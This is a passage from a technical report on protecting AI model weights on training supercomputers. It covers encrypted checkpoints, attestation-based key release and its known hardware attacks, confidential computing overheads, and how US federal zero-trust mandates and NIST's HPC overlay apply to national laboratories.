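$$10^{12} \times 14 \text{ bytes} = 14 \text{ TB}, \qquad \frac{14 \text{ TB}}{1{,}000} = 14 \text{ GB}, \qquad \frac{14 \text{ GB}}{2 \text{ GB/s}} = 7 \text{ seconds}$$

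The assumed 2 gigabytes a second is cautious for current hardware. Asad and Grunseid measured about 13.9 gigabytes a second on one core of a recent server processor, which would cut the encryption time to about one second. Even a seven-second pause every half hour would take up 0.4% of the training time, and a node can avoid most of the pause by copying the shard to main memory and encrypting it there while the GPUs continue training.

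Storage is more likely than encryption to be the bottleneck. To save the whole checkpoint in one minute, each node would have to write 0.23 gigabytes a second, about a ninth of what one core can encrypt.

The software around the cipher can slow writes far more than the cipher itself. In tests on a parallel file system, Nolte and colleagues found that encryption reduced one node's streaming writes from 2.8 to 0.6 gibibytes a second. At those speeds, a 14-gigabyte shard would take about 22 seconds to write instead of 5. The encryption tool's own benchmark ran at about 2.3 gibibytes a second, so the cipher wasn't the main cause of the slowdown. With a newer Linux kernel and the files held in memory, encrypted writes reached about 80% of the unencrypted speed. An operator should time a complete save before deciding that encryption adds little delay.

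### How a node obtains a key

Suppose a job has failed and is restarting, and one of its nodes needs to read a shard.

1. The node asks a key broker, a service in front of the KMS, for the shard's data key. It presents the job's workload identity.
2. The verifier, which checks attestation reports for the broker, sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The node creates a temporary key pair in protected memory. Its CPU and GPUs return signed measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of the firmware, drivers and system software that the node loaded. The signed evidence also covers the challenge and the temporary public key.
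4. The verifier checks that the signatures come from genuine chips, that the challenge is the one it sent, and that the measurements match approved values.
5. The policy engine combines this result with the job's identity and the scheduler's records, and decides whether to allow the release.
6. If it does, the KMS decrypts the data key and the broker encrypts it again with the node's temporary public key. Only that node can open it.
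7. The node opens the key and decrypts the shard. The broker logs the release.

NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes much the same sequence for containers on Kubernetes, using an open-source broker called Trustee. NVIDIA says that Trustee, by default, refuses requests from any machine that hasn't presented valid evidence. The GPU's evidence is hard to fake in software because, as NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains, each Blackwell GPU signs with a private key built in at the factory, which neither software nor firmware can read.

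The challenge stops an intruder from reusing an old report. Including the temporary key in the signed evidence prevents a relay attack, in which an intruder forwards the challenge to a healthy node, presents that node's report as their own, and receives the data key. Without it, the broker couldn't verify which machine it was sending the data key to.

Relay attacks are harder to rule out when attestation covers many components. A restart on 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each produces at least 9,000 signed reports, one for each server's CPU environment and one for each GPU. The verifier must also check that the nine reports from each server belong together. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, raised this problem in a talk on attesting whole racks and named relay and substitution as the attacks to prevent. They also described gaps in the standards for attestation policy, so an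 operator may have to write rules that work with only one supplier's products.

### A sample policy

This policy would let a job read its own checkpoints after a failure.

| Condition | Example rule | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Job 48213 is running, and the requesting node is on its current list | Scheduler |
| User | The person who signed the job script still belongs to the project | Identity service |
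| Files | The shard belongs to one of this job's two latest checkpoints | Checkpoint catalogue |
| System software | Firmware, drivers and system image match approved versions, and confidential computing is on | Attestation report |
| Training code | A named reviewer has signed this version | Code signature |
| Time window | The date is between 1 March and 30 April, and the attestation is less than five minutes old | KMS clock |
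| Second approver | One of four named people, other than the job's owner, has approved this job and this code version | Approval signed with a hardware key |
| Any other request | Refuse | None needed |

The second approver's rule has to allow for frequent restarts. Meta recorded almost eight unexpected interruptions a day while training Llama 3. At that rate, approving each restart separately would mean almost eight approvals a day, some in the middle of the night. People who approve that many requests soon stop reading them. Under the sample policy, one approval covers every restart of the same job with the same code. A new code version, or a different job that needs to read the weights, requires another approval.

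A list of approved versions works for drivers, but training code changes too often for one, so the policy relies on a reviewer's signature for that code. This makes the reviewer a good target for anyone who wants to steal the model.

The broker itself has to verify the signature on the job script, because an intruder may have forged the user ID that Slurm reports.

A common format for key-release policies would make it easier to move a model between sites. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one attempt at this, the Weight Custody Manifest from the company OPAQUE. The manifest's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips, so it doesn't yet show that the format works on a real cluster.

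### A precedent in Göttingen

Nolte and colleagues' signed job scripts are part of a larger system built in 2022 at GWDG, a computing centre in Göttingen, Germany. The system also includes a simpler form of policy-based key release.

The user encrypts the data and a software container on their laptop. They upload the encrypted files to the cluster and send the keys separately to HashiCorp Vault, a key management system. Vault issues a short-lived, single-use token. The user puts the token in the job script, encrypts the script, and then signs it. After checking the signature, the secure node decrypts the script and exchanges the token for the keys. If it can't get the keys, it kills the job.

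The single-use token also helps users detect theft, because if a thief uses it first, the legitimate job fails and the user knows that something is wrong. A server in front of Vault returns keys only to the addresses of secure nodes. An attacker can fake one of these addresses in the request, but the reply still goes to the real node.

In 1,000 test runs with three keys per job, the whole procedure added an average of 6.63 seconds, which is trivial for a job that lasts hours or weeks.

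The design has no hardware attestation, so a compromised image server would go undetected. It also covers only single-node jobs, and the paper leaves multi-node jobs to future work. A 1,000-node job would need either 1,000 single-use tokens or a shared workload identity that each node can prove it holds.

US government centres have been moving in a similar direction. In a pattern Lee reports from the 2025 meeting of supercomputing security staff, users and data arrive in a "landing zone", and computing takes place in a more strictly protected area without interactive logins. A strong KMS controls the keys, and staff dispose of data by destroying its key. Removing interactive logins makes sense because someone logged in to a node could try to read the key after the KMS releases it.

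Lee lists KMS products including Vault and Fortanix, along with WEKA storage that keeps the keys on the client side. Lee describes this more protected kind of computing as moving from theory to pilots. In the slides, Lee also calls for standard procedures for destroying keys and standard ways to connect a KMS to a supercomputer, so each centre is probably still working out many of the details itself.

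### Changing keys and destroying them

Operators replace master keys at regular intervals to limit how much one stolen key can open. With envelope encryption, this takes little computation because the KMS has to re-encrypt only the data keys, not the checkpoints. A laboratory that keeps 90 of the 14-terabyte checkpoints has 1.26 petabytes of data but only 90,000 data keys, which take up about 3 megabytes.

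The laboratory also has to find and delete the data keys encrypted under the old master key, including copies in backups. Otherwise, someone who steals the old master key can still decrypt them. If a thief already has a data key, changing the master key doesn't help, and the laboratory must re-encrypt the shard with a new data key. Re-encryption doesn't protect any copy of the old shard that the thief has taken.

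Destroying a key, known as crypto-shredding, makes everything encrypted with it unreadable. This is useful on a parallel file system, where one checkpoint may be spread over hundreds of drives and traces can survive deletion. It also works on hard-to-reach backups, such as tapes in another building.

To make a checkpoint permanently unreadable, the operator has to destroy a key that exists only in the KMS. Deleting the encrypted data keys isn't enough, because each one is stored beside its shard and copied with it. If a single master key covers the whole project, destroying it makes every checkpoint unreadable. To avoid this, the operator can add a layer in which the KMS holds one key for each checkpoint, and that key encrypts the checkpoint's 1,000 data keys. The operator can then destroy one checkpoint's key and still read the other 89 checkpoints.

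A dishonest administrator could also use key deletion to sabotage a training run quickly, since deleting a single key could make months of work and all its backups unreadable. The KMS should therefore require two people to approve a deletion and wait several days before carrying it out. Losing the master keys by accident is just as bad, so the operator also needs at least one protected backup of them. When the operator destroys a key on purpose, it has to destroy the backup copy too.

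### Restarts during a KMS outage

A running job doesn't need the KMS, because its nodes already hold the weights in memory and can save new checkpoints if they encrypt the data keys with a public key. But a job that fails has to read a checkpoint to restart, and if the KMS is down at that point, 8,000 GPUs may sit idle. At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost $24,000 an hour.

Running several copies of the KMS and the broker is the obvious precaution, but the product may not include it. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* leaves the operator to configure high availability for Trustee and its connection to an external KMS.

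The verifier can fail too, since it may depend on NVIDIA's online service. Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover* explains that this service also holds the approved values for GPU firmware, so a cluster with no outside connection would need its own verifier and a copy of those values.

A small backup broker inside the cluster could cover short outages. The KMS would give it the key for the latest checkpoint and a signed permission valid for, say, four hours. The broker could then release data keys to the job's existing nodes and a few approved spares after checking their attestation locally. This puts a valuable key in one more place, so the broker needs to run on a protected machine with no access to older checkpoints.

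For a longer failure, the laboratory can divide an emergency copy of the master key among five people so that any three can restore it. They should practise restoring it before they need to.

Some restarts fail because of the GPU's settings. NVIDIA (2025) advises operators to keep a setting called persistence mode on. Without it, the driver shuts down when no program is using the GPU, which destroys the keys for the GPU's encrypted connection to the CPU. The GPU must then reset and clear its memory before it can make a new connection.

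### Restarts on a different number of nodes

A job that saved its checkpoint on 1,000 nodes may have to restart on 800, so the stored data keys shouldn't be tied to particular machines. The broker ties a key to a node only when releasing it, which lets any approved node take over any shard.

With 800 nodes, each has to load 1.25 shards' worth of data. If the nodes take consecutive portions, each needs parts of two shards, and the broker makes 1,600 releases instead of 1,000. The job should encrypt each shard in smaller blocks, each with its own code to detect changes. Otherwise, a node that needs a quarter of a shard has to read and decrypt all of it to check that nobody has altered it.

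Giving every node the checkpoint's own key, which decrypts all 1,000 data keys, would be simpler. This exposes little extra in a fully sharded job, since the whole model passes through every node anyway. When a job splits the model into pipeline stages, a separate key for each stage limits each node to its own stage's weights, and this still works if the number of nodes in a stage changes.

### Confidential computing across many nodes

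On an ordinary node, root can read a released key from memory. Attested key release therefore gives much more protection when the node also uses confidential computing to stop root from reading the job's memory. NVIDIA describes using both on rented machines, where the model stays encrypted until attestation succeeds and the broker releases the key into the protected memory.

This works well on a single server, where Blackwell systems can protect up to eight GPUs together. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its container software require all the GPUs on a server to use confidential mode, and a job that uses several GPUs must place them all in one virtual machine. A server therefore can't run a protected job beside an unprotected one.

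NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance for answering users' questions, but training involves more communication. Besides the 11% and 13% slowdowns already described, Asad and Grunseid measured a 24% slowdown for the dense model when it used 8-bit arithmetic. Faster arithmetic shortens each step, so the encrypted communication takes up a larger share of it.

The main obstacle for a large job is still that data must pass through the CPU to reach the fabric. NVIDIA's 2025 guide confirms that confidential mode doesn't support GPUDirect RDMA, the direct route. Asad and Grunseid measured the encrypted path to the CPU at about 10 gigabytes a second for one GPU. Each GPU in a server like Lablup's has a fabric port that can carry 50 gigabytes a second. If all eight GPUs kept up the measured speed, sending one set of gradients for a 102-billion-parameter model would take about 2.6 seconds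 instead of half a second. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out the time needed to encrypt the traffic again for transfer between servers.

NVIDIA describes its newer Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as a single security domain covering 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. That is nine times as many GPUs as in one Blackwell server, but an 8,000-GPU job would still need 112 racks. Nertney and Gilson's talk covered NVIDIA's approach to confidential computing across several nodes, but there seem to be no published measurements yet of a training job that spans many racks with confidential computing enabled.

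A standard called TDISP could remove the detour through the CPU by letting a network card join the protected environment and exchange data directly with the GPU. Asad and Grunseid expect this to restore direct RDMA, but their system lacked the necessary hardware and driver support.

In October 2026 NVIDIA also launched Confidential Bare Metal for AI laboratories that rent whole servers. The laboratory runs and verifies the machines itself, and the company that owns them stays outside the trusted boundary. This fits training better than a virtual machine shared with other software does, but it doesn't by itself make the fabric faster.

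Outsiders can check only part of this technology. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* notes that NVIDIA has published some of the code, but that most components are closed and many technical details remain undefined. A laboratory that uses the technology must therefore largely trust NVIDIA's own testing.

### Approved programs and false attestation

GPUs compute with unencrypted weights, so the weights remain unencrypted inside the protected environment for as long as the job runs. Confidential computing prevents the host from reading them, but any program inside the environment may be able to.

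A key policy also can't control what an approved program does. Suppose a reviewer signs a program that converts checkpoints to another format, and a mistake in its settings makes it write the result to shared storage without encryption. Every condition in the sample policy is met, but the weights are still exposed. A dishonest engineer could cause the same exposure deliberately.

The Göttingen design partly solves this problem by letting the job's container write only to an encrypted volume, so even a careless program can't leave unencrypted files on the shared system. An operator could do the same for training jobs and block their other network connections. The program could still hide information in its logs or in the weights it is allowed to save.

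Attestation can give a false result. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that enclaves separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from the customer whose data it processes. Three attacks published in 2025, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, undermined that separation. All three require physical access to the server to attach a device that can observe its memory traffic.

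The first two worked only on DDR4, an older memory standard. TEE.fail works on DDR5, which current servers use, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that it extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. With such a key, an attacker can sign a false report. The researchers used this to run AI work outside any protected environment while passing NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which depends on the CPU's protection.

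Intel and AMD published advisories, according to SecurityWeek. SC Media reports that neither company plans a fix, and both consider physical attacks of this kind outside what these products are designed to stop.

These attacks matter more to a laboratory that rents servers than to one with its own guarded data centre. When a laboratory rents, the company that owns the building has physical access to every machine, and confidential computing is supposed to keep that company out. A laboratory with its own data centre already has to keep strangers away from its servers, so the attacks mainly add to the damage a dishonest technician could do.

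In the release protocol, a false report would pass step 4, and the broker would then encrypt the data key for the attacker's machine. If the verifier accepts any genuine chip, the attacker can buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and use it to sign a false report. The operator should also keep a list of the individual CPUs and GPUs in its cluster and release keys only to those. An attacker would then have to tamper with one of the listed servers and still satisfy the rules about the job, its user and the second approver.

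## United States federal mandates and the national laboratories

A private AI company can decide which protections are worth the expense, but US government supercomputing centres have less choice because federal rules have called for zero trust since 2021. Contractors such as universities operate 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, several of which run some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Rules written for government offices therefore apply to most of these supercomputers only through contracts.

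### What the federal rules require

Executive Order 14028, which President Biden signed in May 2021, gave each agency 60 days to write a plan for adopting zero trust. It also told agencies to adopt multi-factor authentication and to encrypt data in storage and in transit. In January 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-22-09, which set more specific goals for agencies to meet by 30 September 2024, the end of that fiscal year.

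The memorandum's goals suit an office better than a cluster. Agencies had to give staff phishing-resistant logins, keep complete inventories of their devices, and treat every application as if it were open to the internet. The encryption goals focused on web traffic and DNS lookups. Gradients crossing a fabric are neither, so an agency could meet those two goals without encrypting any training traffic.

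The Defense Department published its own zero-trust strategy in November 2022. It lists 152 activities, and the department's organisations have until 30 September 2027 to complete the 91 that make up the "target level". The strategy covers the department's supercomputing centres but not the Energy Department's laboratories. *Implementing Zero Trust on HPC* (Indiviglio, Bewtra and colleagues, 2023) quotes the department's reference architecture, which calls for "continual verification of each user, device, application, and transaction". If each RDMA message counted as a transaction, no large training job could comply at a tolerable speed, so the centres have to interpret the term more loosely.

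The Department of Energy (2024) issued its current cybersecurity rule, Order 205.1D, in April 2024. The order's long-term goal is for every application to run inside its own perimeter. Each of the department's main offices must write a zero-trust plan and update it every year. The order calls for encrypting all data at rest and in transit, but only "if technically feasible", which could allow an unencrypted fabric.

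### How a rule reaches a contractor-run laboratory

An OMB memorandum binds the Energy Department, but not the university or company that runs a laboratory. The department passes the requirements on to the operator through an attachment to Order 205.1D, which contracting officers add to each operating contract. Any new OMB policy has to go through the contract process before the laboratory must comply.

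The laboratory then sets out its own measures in a cybersecurity plan. An authorising official, who must be a federal employee, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and gives each system permission to operate.

The contractor attachment is much less detailed than the rest of the order. For the department's own offices, Order 205.1D requires phishing-resistant login on every system and monitoring software on every endpoint. The attachment has one line on zero trust, which requires the laboratory to "establish and maintain" a plan that fits the department's. It sets no deadline and specifies no technical measures. The detailed requirements can still apply to the laboratory through the plan of the office that oversees it, but that office may adjust them according to risk.

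The authorising official can also waive a requirement. The site must document how it handles waivers, and the overseeing office keeps a record of them. A waiver makes a particular official responsible for the risk, which is better than quietly ignoring a rule. But the order doesn't require anyone to publish the waivers, so an outsider can't tell from the order which protections a given supercomputer has.

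### Classified supercomputers

The Energy Department treats all its classified systems as national security systems, a legal category to which OMB's memorandum and NIST's guidelines don't automatically apply. National Security Memorandum 8, which President Biden signed in January 2022, extended the aims of Executive Order 14028 to these systems, including the requirement for a zero-trust plan.

Order 205.1D incorporates these rules for laboratories that run classified machines. They must use multi-factor login and encrypt data at rest and in transit, and only the head of the agency can authorise an exception. Read literally, this is stricter than the rule for unclassified machines. A laboratory could leave an unclassified fabric unencrypted because encryption isn't technically feasible, but the same choice on a classified machine would need approval from the top of the department. (The detailed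 rules for classified systems may accept physical protection of the cables instead.)

The weapons laboratories (Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia) belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-independent agency within the Energy Department whose administrator can set separate policies. Two supercomputers of the same model can therefore fall under different zero-trust rules, depending on which laboratory runs them and whether they are classified.

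### The rules in late 2026

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14306* (2025) amended two earlier cybersecurity orders, but MeriTalk reports that it left the zero-trust provision of Executive Order 14028 (2021) unchanged. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) describes a broader shift, in which the new order moves some federal cybersecurity responsibilities to industry and drops others.

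The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the zero-trust plans of 22 civilian agencies. GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026) reports that only five had addressed the selected OMB and NIST guidance by August 2026, almost two years after OMB's deadline. The other 17 gave reasons that included a lack of staff and money. *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (Bracken, 2026) lists the five, which do not include the Energy Department.

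The article's headline overstates the audit's findings, because GAO assessed whether the agencies' plans followed the guidance, not whether their systems met it. An agency could have a complete plan and weak protection, or the reverse. The audit therefore shows that the department responsible for a particular supercomputer hadn't finished planning, but little about the supercomputer itself.

Order 205.1D still applied to at least one laboratory after a large revision of the department's rules in August 2026. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) reports that the department revised or cancelled about 58 directives, 34 of them in Berkeley's contract. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* records more than 30 resulting changes on 18 August, but still lists Order 205.1D as in effect since the contract began. The contract's list matters more to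 a laboratory than the department's catalogue, because a cancelled order still binds a contractor until its contract is changed.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Main zero-trust requirement | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14028 (2021) | Federal agencies | Write a plan | Zero-trust provision unchanged by the 2025 order |
| OMB memorandum M-22-09 (2022) | Federal agencies, but not for national security systems | Meet specific goals by 30 September 2024 | Deadline passed; many agencies' plans still incomplete |
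| Defense Department strategy (2022) | Defense organisations | Reach the target level by 30 September 2027 | Deadline still ahead |
| Energy Department Order 205.1D (2024) | The department's offices, and contractors through their contracts | Keep a zero-trust plan | Still in Fermilab's contract |
| NIST SP 800-234 (2026) | Nobody directly; agencies and private operators may adopt it | None; adjusts standard security controls for supercomputers | Final since May 2026 |

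### NIST's overlay for supercomputers

Federal agencies choose security controls from a NIST catalogue, SP 800-53. A control is a single requirement, such as ending a login session after a set time. NIST also publishes baselines, which are sets of controls from the catalogue for systems of low, moderate or high impact. An overlay adjusts a baseline for a particular kind of system.

NIST published SP 800-234, an overlay for supercomputers, on 4 May 2026. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) start from the moderate baseline and tailor 60 controls, with guidance specific to each zone of the machine where needed. Only two of the 17 authors work at NIST. Most others work at organisations that run supercomputers, including Argonne, Livermore, Los Alamos, Sandia, NASA and the Defense Department. They know which controls would break a running job, but some work for organisations that would have to pay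 for stricter controls.

The draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), came out a year earlier. It added one control to the 287 in the moderate baseline, a limit on how many interactive sessions a user can have open at once, and left 228 of the resulting 288 unchanged. The final version has the same baseline and the same number of tailored controls, but NIST may have changed the wording of individual ones. A laboratory that plans to rely on the draft's guidance should check it against the final text.

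Several of the draft's changes make a supercomputer more secure. Users may reach only the compute nodes the scheduler has assigned to them. Operators should clear a GPU's memory before giving it to the next user, and administrators should reach the management zone by a path separate from the users' path. Four other controls, on encryption, multi-factor login, re-authentication and session termination, move away from zero trust.

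#### SC-8: encrypting internal traffic

The SC-8 control protects data in transit from eavesdropping and alteration. The draft leaves it unchanged for connections from outside the machine. For traffic inside the machine, Guo and colleagues write that encryption "may not be practical at this time" and suggest a private, non-routable network instead. Such a network has no path to or from the outside, so someone on the internet can't send packets to it.

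Relying on a private network to protect internal traffic relaxes NIST's second tenet because it makes trust depend on network location. The tenet requires traffic from inside a network to meet the same requirements as traffic from outside. A private network is useful against outsiders, but an intruder on a compute node is already inside it.

The argument for the exception is that encryption slows training. Asad and Grunseid's 13% slowdown on a single server suggests that encryption inside a training cluster is possible but would reduce performance significantly. At an Amazon Web Services event covered in GovCIO Media's *AWS Summit*, Guo said that efficient encryption and a zoned design can improve security without hurting performance. That may hold for logins, storage and management traffic, which are much lighter than the exchange of gradients. An operator could encrypt those first and leave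 only the fabric unencrypted.

#### IA-2: one multi-factor login

Under the draft's version of IA-2, a user needs multi-factor authentication to enter the supercomputer but may then connect from node to node under the same identity without a second factor. The operator should ask for a second factor again if the user switches identities, and may also ask for one between zones.

This relaxes the third tenet, because one successful login gives access to many resources. That is still reasonable for a person's connections inside a job, since nobody can type a code for each of 1,000 nodes. The rule about changing identity limits the damage if the machine's software can enforce it. But on a cluster that uses MUNGE, an intruder who has stolen the shared key can forge another user's credential, bypassing both the login and the second factor.

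#### IA-11: logging in again

IA-11 requires users to prove their identity again in certain situations, such as after a fixed time. The draft warns that this can interrupt downloads, debugging sessions and long-running jobs. It adds that "the time to re-authenticate is often set to infinity", so a user may never have to log in again during a session. That setting relaxes the sixth tenet, which calls for checks during access.

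The draft keeps normal re-authentication for administrators. For everyone else, it suggests compensating controls such as a screen lock, which stops a passer-by from using an unattended laptop. But a screen lock doesn't stop a thief who has taken over the session from another machine. An operator can also enforce the lock only on laptops it manages, and many users of national laboratories work for universities.

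A time limit can make a large difference to a stolen session. Suppose that a centre takes 10 days to notice the theft. With no limit, the thief has 240 hours of access, but with a 12-hour limit, the session gives them at most 12. (They may use that time to set up another way in.)

The department's Order 205.1D calls for remote connections to end automatically after 12 hours, so an infinite limit would conflict with that rule at any laboratory whose plan includes it. The laboratory can avoid the conflict by ending the remote connection and letting the job continue, as Isambard-AI does with Slurm jobs.

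The draft goes further for stored data, advising that users need "no additional authorization" once they have entered the machine. This probably means that users shouldn't have to log in again to open files they already have permission to read, since other parts of the draft keep programs and projects apart. Taken literally, however, it would let any user read any project's files, so the operator of a system that holds model weights should adopt the narrower meaning and put it in writing.

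#### AC-12: ending sessions

AC-12 requires a system to end a user's session under set conditions, such as a long period of inactivity. The draft allows a longer inactivity limit on login nodes than an office would use. On compute nodes, operators shouldn't automatically end a session while its job is running. A node may look idle only because it is waiting for another node, and ending its session could hang the whole job.

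The draft recommends tools such as tmux, which keep a program running after the user disconnects. The operator can then end the login session without stopping the work, and the user has to log in again to return to it. BriCS forbids such sessions on Isambard-AI's login nodes. Both policies make sense, because tmux preserves the work but leaves behind a program that can still use the account's access after the user's login certificate expires.

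| Control | What the draft allows | Tenet it relaxes | Compensating measure | Protection against an intruder with root on a node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC-8 | Unencrypted traffic inside the machine | 2: protect all communication | Private, non-routable network | None, since the intruder is already on it |
| IA-2 | One multi-factor login at the entrance | 3: access to one resource at a time | Second factor when changing identity | Little if the intruder can forge Slurm credentials |
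| IA-11 | No time limit on a user's login | 6: checks continue during access | Screen lock; normal checks for administrators | None for users' sessions; some for the management zone |
| AC-12 | No automatic end to a session with a running job | 6: checks continue during access | Tools that separate the work from the login | None, since the job keeps its access |

### Other changes that affect zero trust

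The draft classifies connections between a job's processes on different nodes as authorised internal connections, and for this purpose it treats the whole four-zone machine as one component. This is the enclave model in NIST's zero-trust guide. The connections don't need individual approval, but the processes at each end must be authorised. An operator could enforce that condition in hardware by giving each job its own partition, though the draft doesn't require this.

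Logging is another weak point for an AI cluster. Citing federal guidance, the draft advises operators to log the management zone in most detail, then the access zone, and to give storage and compute nodes lower priority. This saves a lot of disk space and probably suits a cluster that runs weather models. In a training cluster, though, the weights are in the storage and compute zones, so logging those zones least makes NIST's seventh tenet, on collecting information, harder to meet where it matters most.

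The draft also lets operators inspect a copy of incoming and outgoing data so that inspection doesn't slow the original. The original may have left the facility by the time the software recognises stolen weights in the copy. Inspecting a copy can therefore raise an alarm, but it can't enforce policy unless something else blocks the traffic.

Patching can also be slow, because a job may run longer than an organisation's normal patching window. The draft says only that this needs special handling. Training jobs restart often after hardware failures, and these restarts are a convenient time to patch.

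### What practitioners report

The people who run government supercomputers have been discussing zero trust at the main US supercomputing conference for several years. The 2023 session by Indiviglio and colleagues was largely about what the mandates meant. Its organisers, who included Ann Dunkin, then the Energy Department's chief information officer, warned that zero trust might change how programmers design applications.

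By 2025 the organisers were calling zero trust a pressing reality, but many basic questions remained. Indiviglio and colleagues asked about the overhead of checking each request and how to apply fine-grained access rules to petabytes of shared data without disrupting scientists' work. They also asked what to do with older scientific instruments that lack modern security features and might send data straight to a supercomputer for years after their software stops receiving updates.

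In November 2025, Lee summarised that September's security exchange for government supercomputing and reported that zero trust was "moving from theory to pilots". That was more than three years after OMB's memorandum and a year after its deadline. Lee's slides also include the remark "HPC is no longer out of scope", which suggests that some centres had treated supercomputers as exempt from security rules written for offices.

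The attendees' requests to vendors show that gaps in the available products were holding them back. They wanted schedulers and file systems to fully support SELinux, a Linux feature that can restrict even a program running as root and so could help keep tenants' stored files apart. They also asked for usable modes for government-approved encryption. A centre can't comply just by buying products if the ones it needs don't work together yet.

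There was some practical progress. Lee mentions tools that use eBPF to record detailed events on each host, and the Energy Department's assessment office was running simulated attacks whose lessons the sites could share. Simulated attacks are especially useful evidence because they can show whether a boundary stops someone who tries to cross it. The slides don't include the results of these attacks.

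Office networks at the laboratories seem to be further along. MeriTalk reports that Sandia's director of information security, Jason Crenshaw, credited zero trust with cutting firewall policies by 90%. He was speaking about the laboratory's general network, not its supercomputers, at an event run by Zscaler, a zero-trust vendor that works with Sandia. Fewer policies are easier to manage, but the reduction doesn't show how far an intruder could move through the network.

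### The Genesis Mission

The laboratories' supercomputers are also becoming less isolated. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up scientific research with AI. It will connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with commercial cloud services, companies and a much larger group of researchers.

In June 2026, Lee argued in *The Genesis Mission has a security problem* that the programme was moving faster than its security. Federal supercomputers were originally isolated machines with a small group of vetted users. Under the new programme, one researcher's job might run partly at a laboratory and partly in a commercial cloud, using data from outside collaborators. Each of those places has its own accounts and rules, and a stolen credential might work in more than one.

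Lee also warned about the open-source software that AI jobs depend on, since one tampered container image could run on sensitive machines at several sites. A larger and more varied group of users makes suspicious behaviour harder to recognise, and Lee thinks the centres lack the data and analysts to detect it. The proposed remedies are security assessments designed for supercomputers, investment in monitoring, and involving security staff in design from the start.

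Lee organised the security exchange and co-wrote NIST's overlay, but is also a director at ShorePoint, a cybersecurity contractor that could profit if agencies spend more on securing supercomputers. The article describes plausible attacks but doesn't report a break-in at a Genesis site, so it is better evidence of what could go wrong than of how well the programme's defences work.

Lee calls federated identity, which lets people use one organisation's login at another, an almost entirely unsolved problem in federal supercomputing. That looks too strong, because Isambard-AI has shown that thousands of researchers can log in to a national AI supercomputer with university accounts. But this doesn't solve the harder problem Lee raises, which is that a single job may need permissions at a laboratory and a cloud provider at the same time.

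The president's order launching the programme requires the Energy Secretary to ensure that the shared platform meets federal cybersecurity standards, and calls for vetting outside users. Part of Lee's complaint is that those standards don't yet fit AI jobs on this scale. In a comment quoted in SamSearch's *NIST Introduces Cybersecurity Framework for High-Performance Computing*, Lee argued that linking 17 laboratories with private partners draws more attention to the gap that NIST's publications were meant to close. Lee evidently considers the overlay necessary but insufficient.

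The draft overlay relaxes some controls, but Genesis sites must still apply the usual encryption to links between a laboratory and a commercial cloud, because those links leave the supercomputer and count as external connections. Inside the machine, a visiting company's job can still run on the same unencrypted fabric as everyone else's. The draft says a machine with several tenants may need its own overlay, and the Genesis Mission makes such an overlay more urgent.

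### Adaptation or exemption

Supporters of the overlay can argue that it applies zero trust sensibly to an unusual machine. Rose and colleagues allow enclaves and let organisations weigh repeated checks against their cost. Logging out a user mid-job wastes expensive computing time and may do nothing to stop a thief. The draft keeps stricter rules for administrators, whose accounts can do the most damage, and relaxes controls mainly where they would interrupt work.

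Critics can reply that the exceptions cover the part of the machine where zero trust would make the biggest difference. An intruder on one compute node finds unencrypted traffic, connections that already count as authorised, and sessions that may never expire. The number of unchanged controls does little to answer this objection, because many of the 228 cover areas such as staff screening, fire protection and paperwork. A laboratory could have a zero-trust plan, follow the overlay and still leave thousands of nodes trusting each other.

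The draft doesn't use the term "zero trust", so it doesn't claim that a machine that follows it has achieved zero trust. It also doesn't excuse anyone from the federal orders. It does give an authorising official a defensible reason to accept a missing control, and whether that acceptance becomes an exemption in practice depends on what the official asks for in return.

The draft overlay removes the session check on the person without requiring one on the job. The change looks like an adaptation, because a person's login and a job that runs for weeks are different subjects and need different checks, but it leaves a gap. An authorizing official could fill that gap by requiring a new authorization of the job at each checkpoint.

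The encryption guidance is closer to an exemption, because its substitute doesn't address an attacker who is already inside. The operator could protect the fabric better, with little loss of speed, by putting each job in its own partition, having the switches enforce the partitions, and setting the fabric's management keys. The draft describes internal encryption as impractical "at this time" but gives no date for reconsidering. An official who accepts an unencrypted fabric could make the approval expire when the laboratory buys its next machine, since new network cards may by then be able to encrypt RDMA traffic without slowing it too much.

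## Testing a claim that a cluster is zero trust

When a supplier or a laboratory calls its training cluster zero trust, a sceptic can answer that the phrase is only a slogan. The sceptic's argument has three premises:

1. Zero trust requires an access decision for every request.
2. Every message between the nodes of a training job is a request.
3. No cluster can make a decision for every message.

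If all three are true, no training cluster is zero trust. People who work on the problem tend to accept parts of this argument but not its conclusion. Indiviglio and colleagues describe zero trust as a "per-request architecture", but they are looking for a way to apply it to supercomputers. In *Challenges and Tradeoffs of Zero Trust Architecture in High Performance Computing* (2025), Haddock, writing for the security contractor SealingTech, expects continuous checks to be expensive and slow but still thinks a centre can find a balance.

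### Does every message need a decision?

The definition of zero trust supports the per-request premise well. Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate "per-request access decisions" on a network that may already be compromised. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, repeats that definition in its *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023), alongside a presidential advisory committee's view that every transaction needs continual verification.

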